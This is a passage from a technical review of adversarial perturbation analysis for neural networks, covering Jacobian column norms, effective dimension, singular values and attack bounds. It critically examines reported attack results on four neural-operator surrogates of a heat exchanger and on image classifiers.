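The physicists' version largely avoids this. Let D be the formula applied to the squared norms:

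D = (s₁² + ... + s_d²)² / (s₁⁴ + ... + s_d⁴)

Let q_i be input i's share of the sum of squared norms. The largest q_i is ρ(1)², and the q_i² add up to 1/D. The argument used above gives ρ(1)² ≥ 1/D. The largest q_i² can't exceed the sum of all of them, so ρ(1)⁴ ≤ 1/D. Therefore ρ(1) lies between 1/D^(1/2) and 1/D^(1/4), however many inputs the model has. The profile with one dominant input has a D of about 1.7, which places ρ(1) between 0.77 and 0.88. If D were 32, ρ(1) could be at most 0.42. An analyst who wants a single number that rules out a dominant input should therefore compute the effective dimension from squared norms.

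Roy and colleagues point out that ρ(k) can fall below √(k/d_eff), capped at 1, when an attack changes several inputs. With one dominant input, the capped value is nearly 1 at k = 32, but ρ(32) is only 0.92 because the remaining 70 small norms still contribute. They attribute this to the squares in ρ(k), which make the profile more concentrated, but that explanation is doubtful because more concentration raises ρ(k). The simpler reason is that d_eff guarantees the size of only the largest norm, and the next k − 1 can be much smaller.

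Their corrected bound includes the ratio of the k-th largest norm, s_(k), to the largest, s_(1):

ρ(k) ≥ √[(1 + (k − 1)(s_(k)/s_(1))²) / d_eff], or 1 if that is smaller

For the norms 5, 1 and 1 with k = 2, the bound gives 0.76, while the true value is 0.98. The bound is valid but has little practical use, because anyone who knows the k-th largest norm has normally computed and sorted all the norms, and can work out ρ(k) exactly.

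### The two-factor decomposition

Roy and colleagues combine ρ(k) with a measure of overall sensitivity. For an attacker who can move each of k inputs by at most ε, they give the largest first-order change in output, relative to the length of the original output f(x), as

largest relative change = M × ρ(k), where M = ε‖s‖₂ / ‖f(x)‖₂

They call M the magnitude and ρ(k) the concentration. The proof assumes that the Jacobian's columns are perpendicular. The squared lengths of perpendicular changes add up, so moving the k most sensitive inputs by ε changes the output by

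ε √(s_(1)² + ... + s_(k)²)

Multiplying and dividing this by ‖s‖₂ splits it into the two factors. Because ‖s‖₂ cancels in their product, the size of the attack depends only on the k largest norms, ε and the length of the output.

The decomposition is less reliable when Roy and colleagues use it to map which models are vulnerable and which are safe. They count a model as vulnerable when M × ρ(k) exceeds the success threshold, but they draw the border using 1/√d_eff in place of ρ(k). If M/√d_eff exceeds the threshold, the linear forecast predicts a successful attack, but a model for which it doesn't may still be vulnerable. Suppose M is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. For the profile with one dominant input, M/√d_eff is 0.09, well below the threshold, but M × ρ(1) is 0.44, which exceeds it.

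The assumption of perpendicular columns also needs support. Roy and colleagues report that the average cosine between pairs of columns was below 0.05 in their experiments, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. But the average can be this low even when the attacked columns are parallel, because 102 inputs form 5,151 pairs and an attack on three inputs involves only three of them. If those three pairs were exactly parallel and all the others perpendicular, the average cosine would be 0.0006. If the average includes signs, positive and negative cosines can also cancel.

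They add that columns are approximately perpendicular when a model has far more outputs than inputs. That is true of random columns, but a trained model's columns aren't random. One of their four surrogates, POD-DeepONet, builds every output from 32 fixed patterns. Its columns therefore lie in a 32-dimensional space, where at most 32 nonzero columns can be mutually perpendicular.

### Attacks when columns are not perpendicular

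Much of the decomposition survives without this assumption. Take the k inputs with the largest norms and move each of them by ε, up or down according to a coin toss. Let r_i be +1 or −1 for input i, and let j_i be its column. The squared length of the predicted change is

ε² (sum of s_i² + 2 × sum of r_i r_l (j_i · j_l) over all pairs i < l)

For any pair, the product r_i r_l is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the second sum averages to zero. The average squared length over all patterns of signs is therefore ε² times the sum of the squared norms. At least one pattern must reach or exceed the average, and the attacker is free to choose it. The upper limit for a sparse attack is the same as before, ε times the sum of the k largest norms. The best first-order attack on k inputs therefore always satisfies

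ε √(s_(1)² + ... + s_(k)²) ≤ largest change ≤ ε (s_(1) + ... + s_(k))

For the example Jacobian with columns (3, 4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), moving inputs 1 and 2 in the same direction changes the output by (3, 5) per unit step, with a squared length of 34. Moving them in opposite directions gives (3, 3), with a squared length of 18. The average squared length is 26, which is the sum of the two squared column norms, 5² + 1². With ε = 0.1, moving both inputs in the same direction changes the output by 0.58, between the limits of 0.51 and 0.60.

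The largest change equals the lower limit when the columns are perpendicular and the upper limit when they are parallel, because the attacker can then choose the signs so that all the changes point the same way. The upper limit is at most √k times the lower one, and exactly √k times when the k norms are equal. The two limits are the same for one input, but they can differ by a factor of up to 1.73 for three inputs and 3.16 for ten. This difference can decide whether an attack counts as successful. If the formula for perpendicular columns predicts a change of 20% from three inputs, the true first-order optimum could be as high as 35%, which would exceed a threshold of 30%.

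For columns that overlap, Roy and colleagues' own lower bound subtracts twice the absolute dot product of every pair from the sum of their squared lengths, then takes the square root. With three parallel columns of length 1, that leaves 3 − 6 = −3 under the square root. The coin-toss argument gives √3, and the true optimum is 3.

Overlap can also change which inputs the attacker should pick. Suppose three inputs have the columns (1, 0), (0, 0.95) and (0.9, 0). The two columns with the largest norms are perpendicular, so moving inputs 1 and 2 by ε each changes the output by 1.38ε. Inputs 1 and 3 have parallel columns, and moving them by the same amount changes it by 1.9ε. An attacker who ranked inputs by column norm would choose inputs 1 and 2, the less effective pair. The limits still hold, since 1.9 lies between 1.38 and 1.95, but they don't identify the best pair.

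For small k, an analyst can avoid the problem by computing the optimum exactly, using the dot products between columns as well as their norms. With 102 inputs there are 171,700 sets of three, each with four sign patterns that give different lengths, so a computer can easily check all 686,800 combinations. There are about 2 × 10¹³ sets of ten, so larger attacks need an approximation.

When the attacker may change every input, it only has to choose the sign of each change, but there are far too many combinations of signs to check. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) considers approximating the optimum with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The computation grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs, which the paper describes as too slow for large inputs when attacks must be generated quickly.

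### What d_eff adds to the largest norms

If an attacker can change only k inputs, the bounds on the largest first-order effect depend only on the k largest column norms. However, d_eff depends on all the norms, including those of inputs the attacker never changes. Suppose two models each have three inputs with norm 1 and 99 other inputs, whose norms are all 0 in the first model and all 0.1 in the second. In both models, the largest first-order effect an attacker can achieve by changing three inputs is between 1.73ε and 3ε, but d_eff is 3 in the first model and 42 in the second.

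Once the k largest norms are known, d_eff adds nothing to these limits, but it helps compare sparse attacks with dense ones. If the attacker can move every input by up to ε, the largest change lies between ε‖s‖₂ and ε times the sum of all the norms, by the argument about random signs. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower one is √d_eff. The directions of the columns can therefore change the effect of a dense attack by a factor of up to 5.7 when d_eff is 32, but make no difference when d_eff is 1.

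This gives d_eff a concrete meaning, though it isn't the number of inputs an attacker has to change. It also limits how ρ(k) can be interpreted. Roy and colleagues describe ρ(k) as the fraction of a dense attack's damage that an attack on k inputs can achieve. For the profile with one dominant input, that fraction is 88% if the columns are perpendicular and 1/6.45, or about 15%, if they are parallel. Attacking that one input has the same effect in both cases, but a dense attack does much more damage when the columns are parallel.

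The comparison also assumes that the dense attacker has a separate limit on each input. If the limit is instead on the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, and the columns are perpendicular, the best dense attack changes only the most sensitive input. A single-input attack under the same limit can therefore do as much damage as a dense one, whatever the value of d_eff.

Roy and colleagues suggest raising d_eff during training to make models more robust, while also keeping the column norms small. The second condition is essential because adding the same amount to every norm of an uneven profile also raises d_eff, a property that Hurley and Rickard call "rising tide". For example, a profile with one input of norm 1 and 101 of norm 0.01 has a d_eff of 4. If training raised the small norms to 0.054, d_eff would rise to 32, but the dominant input would be as easy to attack as before, and a dense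 attacker could achieve up to three times as much.

### The mean column norm

In their comparison of architectures, Roy and colleagues measure magnitude by the mean column norm and treat it as a separate factor from concentration. But M in their theorem contains the length of the profile, and the two are related through d_eff. The sum of the norms is d times their mean, so the definition of d_eff gives

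‖s‖₂ = d × mean / √d_eff

The mean therefore depends on concentration as well as magnitude. If the largest norm stays fixed and the others shrink towards zero, the mean falls only because the profile has become more concentrated. The table shows four profiles of 102 inputs, each with a largest norm of 1.

| Profile | Mean norm | Length ‖s‖₂ | d_eff | ρ(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
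| One input at 1, the rest at 0.054 | 0.063 | 1.14 | 32 | 0.88 |
| 32 inputs at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.31 | 5.66 | 32 | 0.18 |
| All inputs at 1 | 1.00 | 10.10 | 102 | 0.10 |

Moving the most sensitive input by ε changes the output by ε in all four models, even though the mean norm varies by a factor of 102. A low mean norm and a d_eff near 1 are therefore not evidence that a model is hard to attack through one input.

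The mean column norm and the length ‖s‖₂ are also easy to confuse. Roy and colleagues list the same four figures as mean column norms in one table and as ‖s‖₂ in another. For 102 inputs, the length is at least √102 (about 10) times the mean, so at least one of the labels must be wrong.

When a paper reports only the mean norm and d_eff at a point, a reader can still recover limits on the largest norm. The inequality behind the bound on ρ(1) gives the lower limit, and the upper one holds because no single norm exceeds the length of the profile:

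d × mean / d_eff ≤ s_max ≤ d × mean / √d_eff

With 102 inputs and a d_eff of 1, the largest norm is 102 times the mean. With a d_eff of 32, it is between 3.2 and 18 times the mean. A model with a mean norm of 0.01 and a d_eff of 1 therefore has a largest norm of 1.02. If a second model has a mean norm of 0.1, with equal norms for 32 inputs and zero for the rest, its largest norm is 0.32. The second model's mean is ten times as high, but an attacker limited to one input can change its output less than a third as much.

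## Sensitive directions compared with sensitive inputs

An attacker who can move many inputs at once chooses a direction, meaning the proportions in which the inputs change. Column norms measure sensitivity only to changes in a single input. The worst direction may mix many inputs, and finding it requires the Jacobian's singular values.

### Singular values and singular vectors

The largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest length Jv can have when the input change v has an L2 length of 1. The first right singular vector, v₁, achieves this length. The second singular value, σ₂, is the greatest length Jv can have when v is also perpendicular to v₁, and the remaining singular values are defined in the same way. Moving along a direction with a singular value of 0 has no first-order effect on the output.

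The earlier example, with columns (3, 4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), has these singular vectors:

| Direction | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Singular value | Direction of output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 5.10 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| v₂ | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| v₃ | 0.20 | −0.78 | −0.59 | 0 | None |

With an L2 budget of 0.1, moving along v₁ changes the output by 0.51, compared with 0.50 for moving input 1 alone. The worst direction nearly coincides with the most sensitive input in this example, but the two can differ in general. Moving along v₃ changes all three inputs, and their effects on the output cancel.

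The squared column norms and the squared singular values have the same sum, here 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 and 26 + 1 = 27. The largest singular value is therefore at most ‖s‖₂, the length of the sensitivity profile. It is also at least the largest column norm, because changing one input alone is a move in one possible direction.

The power method finds v₁ without computing the whole Jacobian. It starts from any input direction v, computes Jv, multiplies the result by Jᵀ, rescales to length 1 and repeats. Starting from the direction (1, 1, 1), one round on the example gives (0.98, 0.15, 0.12), which is close to v₁. Each round multiplies the ratio of the v₂ component to the v₁ component by σ₂²/σ₁², which is 1/26 here. A round takes one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs the model has, but convergence is slow when σ₁ and σ₂ are close.

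### One sensitive direction or a hundred

Column norms don't show whether inputs move the output in the same direction, as two Jacobians with 100 inputs illustrate. The first is uvᵀ, where u is an output direction of length 1 and v has 100 equal entries of 0.1. Every column is 0.1 times u, so all the inputs move the output in the same direction. The second is the identity matrix, in which each input moves only its own output. The column norms are equal within each matrix, so both have an effective perturbation dimension (d_eff) of 100.

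The matrix uvᵀ has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0, while the identity has 100 singular values of 1. The table shows the largest first-order output change each of three attackers can cause, and the typical (root-mean-square) change from a random perturbation. It includes 10uvᵀ, whose column norms are all 1, like those of the identity.

| Jacobian | One input moved by 0.1 | L2 budget of 0.1 | L∞ budget of 0.1 | Random direction, L2 length 0.1 |
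|---|---|---|---|---|
| uvᵀ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10uvᵀ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Identity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The last two rows have identical sensitivity profiles, so no summary of the column norms can distinguish them. Yet an attacker who can change every input can do ten times as much damage to 10uvᵀ as to the identity. This requires finding the right direction, because a random one typically does only a tenth of the damage of the best L2 attack on 10uvᵀ, whereas every direction works equally well against the identity.

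A realistic example of the first kind of model is a surrogate whose output depends only on the total heat entering through a wall. Its 100 heat-flux columns are parallel, so the defender can catch every perturbation that has a first-order effect by monitoring one number, the sum of the readings. With the identity, the defender would need to monitor all 100 inputs.

Singular values also stay the same when the analyst rotates the input axes, whereas d_eff can change. Suppose the analyst describes the 100 readings by their suitably scaled average and 99 patterns of deviation from it. The d_eff of uvᵀ falls from 100 to 1, because only the average now affects the output. These new axes suit an attacker who can tamper with a calibration constant that all the sensors share, while the original axes suit one who tampers with sensors individually. Both d_eff and the singular values can change with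 the units, so both need the weighting by allowed displacement.

### Counting sensitive directions

Three measures summarise how many directions a Jacobian responds to. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + ...) / σ₁²

The participation ratio of the singular values applies the formula for d_eff to them in place of the column norms:

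participation ratio = (σ₁ + σ₂ + ...)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + ...)

The entropy-based effective rank starts from each singular value's share of their sum, p_r = σ_r / (σ₁ + σ₂ + ...), and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − ...)

All three equal 1 for uvᵀ and 100 for the identity. They separate when a Jacobian has one strong direction and many weak ones.

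| Singular values | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy-based effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1, 99 of 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of 1, 99 of 0.1 | 2.0 | 60 | 88 |
| 100 of 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, the best L2 attack does ten times as much along the strong direction as along any of the others. The participation ratio and the entropy-based rank hide this, in the same way that d_eff hides a dominant input behind many small column norms. The stable rank has an exact meaning for an L2 attacker, because its definition gives

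σ₁ = ‖s‖₂ / √(stable rank)

A random perturbation of L2 length ε typically changes the output by ε‖s‖₂/√d. The best attack of that length therefore changes the output √(d / stable rank) times as much as random noise does. For the middle row, this factor is about 7.

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, use the participation ratio, which they call Jacobian effective rank. They estimate the leading singular values from a limited number of random probes, because the full Jacobian of an image model is too large to compute. The resulting effective rank can't exceed the number of probes, so values are comparable only when the number of probes is the same. Across 26 pretrained image encoders, effective rank had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy at matching shapes to positions. With random noise as input, the encoders' effective rank averaged about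 31 before training and 18 after.

This is evidence about how well the encoders represent arrangements of objects, and it gives no reason to treat a high or low rank as a sign of robustness. Chung and Kim caution against using the measure as a general score for representations.

The number of outputs limits all three measures. The Jacobian of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 10 logits has at most 10 nonzero singular values, so at least 774 perpendicular input directions have no first-order effect on the logits. The Jacobian of a heat-exchanger surrogate with 102 inputs and 15,908 outputs can have rank 102, so every input direction can have a first-order effect. Finding that attacks use few directions is therefore less surprising for a classifier than for a surrogate.

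### Choosing a measure for the attacker's budget

Each kind of perturbation budget has its own worst case. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) lists which of these worst cases are easy to compute.

| Budget | Largest first-order output length | Computation | Useful summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, or one input with the same range for each | ε × largest column norm | Easy | ρ(1) |
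| L2 | ε × largest singular value | Easy | Stable rank |
| L∞ | ε × the L∞-to-L2 norm of J | NP-hard | Upper and lower bounds |

NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The difficulty depends on how the analyst measures the output. If the analyst measures the largest change in any single output, the worst L∞ attack is easy to find by adding up the absolute values in each row of the Jacobian and taking the largest total. In the three-input example, the totals are 4 and 5, so a budget of 0.1 can change any single output by at most 0.5.

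When the total length of the output change matters, the analyst can combine column norms with σ₁. The best L∞ attack changes the output by at least ε‖s‖₂ and at most ε times the sum of the column norms. The change also can't exceed ε√d·σ₁, since moving every input by ε gives a perturbation of L2 length ε√d.

For both 10uvᵀ and the identity, with ε = 0.1, the column norms place the worst L∞ change between 1 and 10. The upper bound from σ₁ is 10 for 10uvᵀ and 1 for the identity, so the worst change for the identity is exactly 1. In the three-input example, the column norms give the tighter upper bound, 0.70 compared with 0.88 from σ₁, and the true maximum is 0.64. Since both bounds take little compute, an analyst should compute both and use the smaller.

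### Do attacks follow the leading directions?

An iterative gradient attack does almost the same arithmetic as the power method. At each step it computes how the loss changes with the outputs, then multiplies by Jᵀ to get a direction in input space. Roth and colleagues prove that the two match exactly when the loss is the distance between the clean and altered outputs, the step size is unlimited, and the allowed perturbation is small enough for the network to stay on one linear piece.

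They then tested how far it holds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ran ten-step attacks on a seven-layer network, computed every singular vector of the Jacobian at 200 test images, and measured the angle between each vector and the attack. They used the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, so the number of classes didn't limit its rank to ten. The attacks aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors and progressively less with later ones, both in networks with ordinary training and in those trained to resist attacks.

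The experiment supports the linear approximation at the distances attackers use, but the attack method itself produces some of the alignment with the leading singular vectors. An attack that repeatedly multiplies by Jᵀ tends towards those vectors whether or not they are the best directions for causing a misclassification. The ordinary network also departed further from its linear approximation than the networks trained to resist attacks, so its singular vectors are a less reliable guide over the same distance.

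Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, removed a few directions from successful attacks to see whether the attacks still worked. Their network classified MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and limited each perturbation's L2 norm to 10% of the image's.

Their directions come from the network's ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. At each ReLU layer, the method takes the difference between the values before and after the ReLU and maps it back to the input through the weights of the earlier layers, ignoring their ReLUs. The network has seven ReLU layers once its pooling operations are rewritten as ReLUs, so each image gets seven directions. Computing these directions needs no derivatives, and they are not the Jacobian's singular vectors.

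| Change to the AutoAttack perturbations | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.01% |
| Seven random directions removed | 25.42% |
| Seven ReLU directions removed | 9.20% |

Removing the seven sensitive directions, fewer than 1% of the dimensions, stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks. Many attacks only just cross the decision boundary, so a small reduction in the perturbation can undo them. Removing seven random directions typically shortens a perturbation by less than 0.5%, yet it stopped about 9% of the attacks. The share of attacks stopped therefore doesn't measure how much of each perturbation lay in the removed directions.

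Moving along the seven directions one at a time worked much less well. Johnson and Rim tried steps up to three times as long as AutoAttack's budget and changed 7.79% of labels, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Knowing a subspace that attacks use is therefore not enough to identify the attack itself. They tested only one small network and do not claim that the result extends to larger images.

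McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, applied singular vectors to models that predict brain activity from images. Each model predicts the responses of 50 voxels, small volumes of brain tissue in a scan, from 150,528 pixel values, so its Jacobian has at most 50 independent input directions with any first-order effect. The models were about equally accurate, but their leading directions were almost perpendicular, so attacks on one ordinary model did little to the others. An attacker who copies a surrogate therefore can't assume that the two share sensitive directions just because their accuracy is similar.

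The leading singular vector, v₁, produces the largest combined change in the outputs, but an attacker who wants to change one output should follow that output's gradient instead. In the three-input example, an L2 budget of 0.1 changes output 1 by 0.306 along v₁ and by 0.316 along the gradient of output 1. The difference is small here, but if an output's gradient is perpendicular to v₁, moving along v₁ has no first-order effect on that output.

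McNeal and Ratan Murty warn against treating these subspaces as literal predictors of attack strength. For a perturbation of finite size, curvature can change both the best direction of attack and the damage it does. They base this warning on mathematical reasoning rather than experiments, but it applies equally to column norms.

### Attackers who can reach only some directions

The dimension of a subspace available to an attacker is a different quantity from the number of directions to which a model is sensitive. Suppose an attacker can reach k of the d inputs, chosen at random. The model has one output of interest, whose gradient g has entries of similar size. Under an Lp limit, the largest first-order change is ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. On average, the k inputs hold a fraction k/d of the sum of |g_i|^q, so the attacker's effect is roughly proportional to

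ε (k/d)^(1/q)

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required to Find an Adversarial Example?*, found that the success of PGD attacks followed this quantity for p greater than 1. This relationship implies that an attacker who can change only 7 of 784 inputs needs about 11 times the L2 budget, or 112 times the L∞ budget, to succeed as often as one who can change all of them. Under an L2 limit, the same argument applies to an attacker restricted to a random subspace that mixes all the inputs.

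The law describes an attacker limited to whatever inputs are within reach, such as a few compromised sensors. A sparse attacker picks the k best inputs and can do far better if the sensitivity profile is uneven.

Whether a successful attack exists inside a given subspace also depends on how close the input is to the decision boundary. Let h be the lead of the correct class's score over its rival. To first order, the shortest L2 perturbation that removes this lead has length h/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of h. If only a fraction α of the gradient's length lies within the subspace, the attacker needs

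ε ≥ h / (α‖g‖₂)

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) derives lower bounds on the share of inputs on which such attacks can fool the model. The bounds depend on the same two quantities, the ratio of the score to the length of its gradient and the alignment between the gradient and the subspace. A subspace with very few dimensions can therefore be enough for an attack if it lies close to the gradients at many inputs, but a random subspace of the same size is usually almost useless.

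### The effect of the number of inputs

The raw number of inputs, d, can affect vulnerability even if the model's pattern of sensitivity stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument gave an effect that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, provided that the weights keep the same average size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that they don't. Standard initialisation makes the weights smaller when a neuron has more inputs, so that its output keeps a similar scale. Typical weights then have a size proportional to 1/√d, and an L∞ attack that moves all d inputs by ε has an effect proportional to

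ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of ReLU networks at initialisation, the first-order effect of an attack on a logit grows in proportion to √d if the L2 limit does too. They scale the limit this way to keep the typical change per pixel constant. The growth comes entirely from the limit, because the L2 length of each logit's gradient doesn't depend on d. With a fixed L2 limit, the effect stays the same as d increases. Each pixel also matters less in a larger image, which is relevant to attackers who change only a few pixels.

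| Attacker | Effect on a logit when the number of inputs quadruples |
|---|---|
| Every input may move by a fixed ε | Doubles |
| L2 limit rises in proportion to √d | Doubles |
| L2 limit stays fixed | Unchanged |
| One typical input may move by a fixed amount | Halves |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the result held after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side, copying neighbouring pixels to fill the space. The number of inputs, d, rose 64-fold, so √d rose eightfold. The L1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d and the networks became more vulnerable, but accuracy on unattacked images stayed the same.

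Copying pixels adds no information, and a network that averaged the copies would be no more vulnerable than before. The growth in vulnerability must therefore come from how networks learn to use their inputs. Training on PGD attacks reduced this growth, and strong enough training eliminated it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same training strength.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, worked in the opposite direction and shrank high-resolution images, so the larger versions contained more detail. They trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images, at 64 to 400 pixels per side. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This threshold fell consistently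 as resolution rose, including for networks with defences. Producing a chosen wrong label took modestly more distortion than producing any wrong label, and this difference also shrank as resolution rose.

The threshold per pixel can fall as resolution rises even if the whole perturbation stays the same length. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side raises the number of inputs about 39-fold, so if the required L2 length stayed the same, the mean squared change would fall by that factor. The √d result predicts this pattern when the lead of the correct class stays similar. Higher resolution may therefore give no advantage to an attacker with a fixed L2 budget, but it helps one with a fixed budget per pixel a lot.

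The cause is still unsettled. One family of theories relies on a property of many high-dimensional spaces, in which almost every point lies close to the boundary of any large region. Their proofs assume that the images of each class are spread fairly smoothly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the volume each class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as the number of inputs grows. This violates the assumption, so the proofs don't establish that such attacks are unavoidable for these images. The experiment with copied pixels suggests that the networks are responsible, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the data.

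Among networks with the same number of inputs, gradient size predicted vulnerability well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, using several kinds of gradient penalty and attack-based training at many strengths. They then ran PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range. Networks with a larger average loss gradient were more vulnerable, and the relationship followed nearly the same curve for every training method.

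The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were also almost exactly proportional across these networks. For a single output such as the loss, d_eff is the square of the ratio between those norms, so concentration hardly varied and the differences in vulnerability came mainly from magnitude. The experiment is therefore good evidence that steeper networks are easier to attack, but it can't show whether concentration predicts vulnerability.

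Gradients measured on training data can make a network look safer than it is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, the average loss gradient shrank on training images but grew on test images. The gap widened in proportion to √d. They suggest that away from the training points, networks drift back towards the steep gradients they had at initialisation. Part of the gap could also come from the loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is confident and right, as it usually is on training images. Either way, an analyst should measure sensitivity at inputs the model didn't see in training.

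## The test on four neural surrogates of a heat exchanger

Roy and colleagues measured sensitivity profiles at 50 inputs held out from training and attacked each surrogate on 310 such inputs. Their results show how well d_eff and the column norms predict what a derivative-free search finds.

### The surrogates and the attacks

The data come from 1,546 simulations of fluid flowing through a compact heat exchanger with an internal fin. The simulations differ only in the inlet speed, the inlet temperature and the height of the heating curve along the wall, which is always half a sine wave (Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*). A surrogate receives the speed, the temperature and 100 readings of the curve, so it has 102 inputs although the data vary in only three ways.

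A simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, while a surrogate takes about 2 milliseconds. All four surrogates are neural operators, networks that turn input conditions into a whole field. They encode the inlet values and the heating curve separately and differ mainly in the steps that follow.

| Surrogate | How it produces the output | Error on unaltered test cases |
|---|---|---|
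| MIMONet | Joins both encodings to an encoding of the output position and passes them to a further network | 1.34% |
| NOMAD | Adds the two encodings, multiplies them by an encoding of the position and passes the result to a further network | 1.28% |
| S-DeepONet | Reads the heating curve one value at a time with a recurrent network, then weights 256 learned spatial patterns | 1.45% |
| POD-DeepONet | Predicts weights for fixed patterns extracted from the training data | 1.52% |

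The attacks use differential evolution, the gradient-free search described earlier. Its population has 40 candidates for attacks on one input and 400 for attacks on ten, and the search runs for up to 150 generations. Roy and colleagues attacked every surrogate on every test case with 1, 3, 5 and 10 altered inputs, for a total of 4,960 attacks.

### Attack success rates

An attack succeeds in the table below if it changes the output by more than 30% of its original length.

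| Surrogate | d_eff | Mean column norm | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% |

POD-DeepONet is the easiest to attack through one input, both here and at a 20% threshold, but attacking more of its inputs hardly helps. S-DeepONet goes from 17.1% to 94.5% when the attacker controls two more inputs. The largest change any attack caused was 37.0% for POD-DeepONet, 38.3% for MIMONet, 47.7% for NOMAD and 62.8% for S-DeepONet.

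Every successful one-input attack on POD-DeepONet, NOMAD and MIMONet altered the inlet speed or the inlet temperature. On S-DeepONet, 79% of the successful one-input attacks altered one of these two inputs, and the other 21% altered a heat-flux reading.

Roy and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls by a factor of 25 to 42, but they compare the largest changes with a clean error of about 1.5% that is measured on a different scale. Successful one-input attacks on MIMONet changed the pressure field by 73% on average. Pressures in the data are close to 100,000 pascals and span 3,930, so a 73% change in pascals would be about 18 times that span. The attack percentages must therefore refer to outputs rescaled to run from −1 to 1, whereas the clean errors refer to physical units.

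The comparison is fairer for the two smaller velocity components, because their ranges are almost centred on zero, so rescaling barely affects their relative errors. For MIMONet, successful one-input attacks changed these components by 15% and 35%, which is still about 9 and 23 times their clean errors of 1.7% and 1.5%.

Random changes did far less damage. Roy and colleagues ran 50 random attacks on each test case within the same limits, and the success rate never exceeded 8.7% and was 1.0% with three inputs altered on S-DeepONet. Similarly, Kobayashi and colleagues found that Gaussian noise of half a standard deviation on every input raised the error of a differently built MIMONet by only about 14% of its original value.

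These tests show that accidental corruption is unlikely to do much harm, but they aren't evidence that attacks are hard to find. The random attacker had 50 tries, while the evolutionary search had up to 6,000 for a one-input attack. With 6,000 tries spread over 102 inputs, a random search would test about 59 values of each input and find almost the same one-input attacks.

### Detection and transfer between models

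Roy and colleagues also checked whether the altered outputs looked abnormal, using a standard test that flags any value more than three standard deviations from normal. The test missed all the successful one-input attacks but caught most of the larger ones, including every successful three-input attack on S-DeepONet.

For POD-DeepONet, the share of attacks that escape detection falls from 100% with one altered input to 28% with three, yet the average error in each field hardly changes. This is puzzling because the extra inputs are heat-flux readings, whose column norms in this model are about 10⁻¹². If they have no effect on the output, altering them can't make the output look more abnormal. One possible explanation is that the detection test also covered the altered inputs.

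Attacks designed against S-DeepONet succeeded on the other surrogates only 2% to 6% of the time. Roy and colleagues suggest on this basis that combining different architectures would protect against attacks. The evidence is thinner for the other three models. The reported percentages are consistent with samples of 47 attacks for S-DeepONet but only 8, 11 and 17 for the others. If these counts are successes out of 50 test cases, they exactly match the success rates for three-input attacks in another of their experiments, although these results are labeled as one-input attacks. Attacks designed against NOMAD also succeeded four times as often on S-DeepONet as on NOMAD itself, which doesn't suggest that models protect one another.

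### Column norms and the inputs that the search chose

The most direct evidence for column norms comes from the correlation Roy and colleagues calculated between each column-norm profile and how often the search chose each of the 100 heat-flux readings.

| Surrogate | Correlation between column norm and frequency of attack |
|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 0.99 |
| NOMAD | 0.57 |
| MIMONet | 0.50 |
| POD-DeepONet | −0.47 |

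For S-DeepONet, the search settled on the last three readings on the wall, which have the largest norms, even though it had no access to derivatives. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent network, which updates an internal state after each reading and passes on only the final state, so the last readings have the most direct influence.

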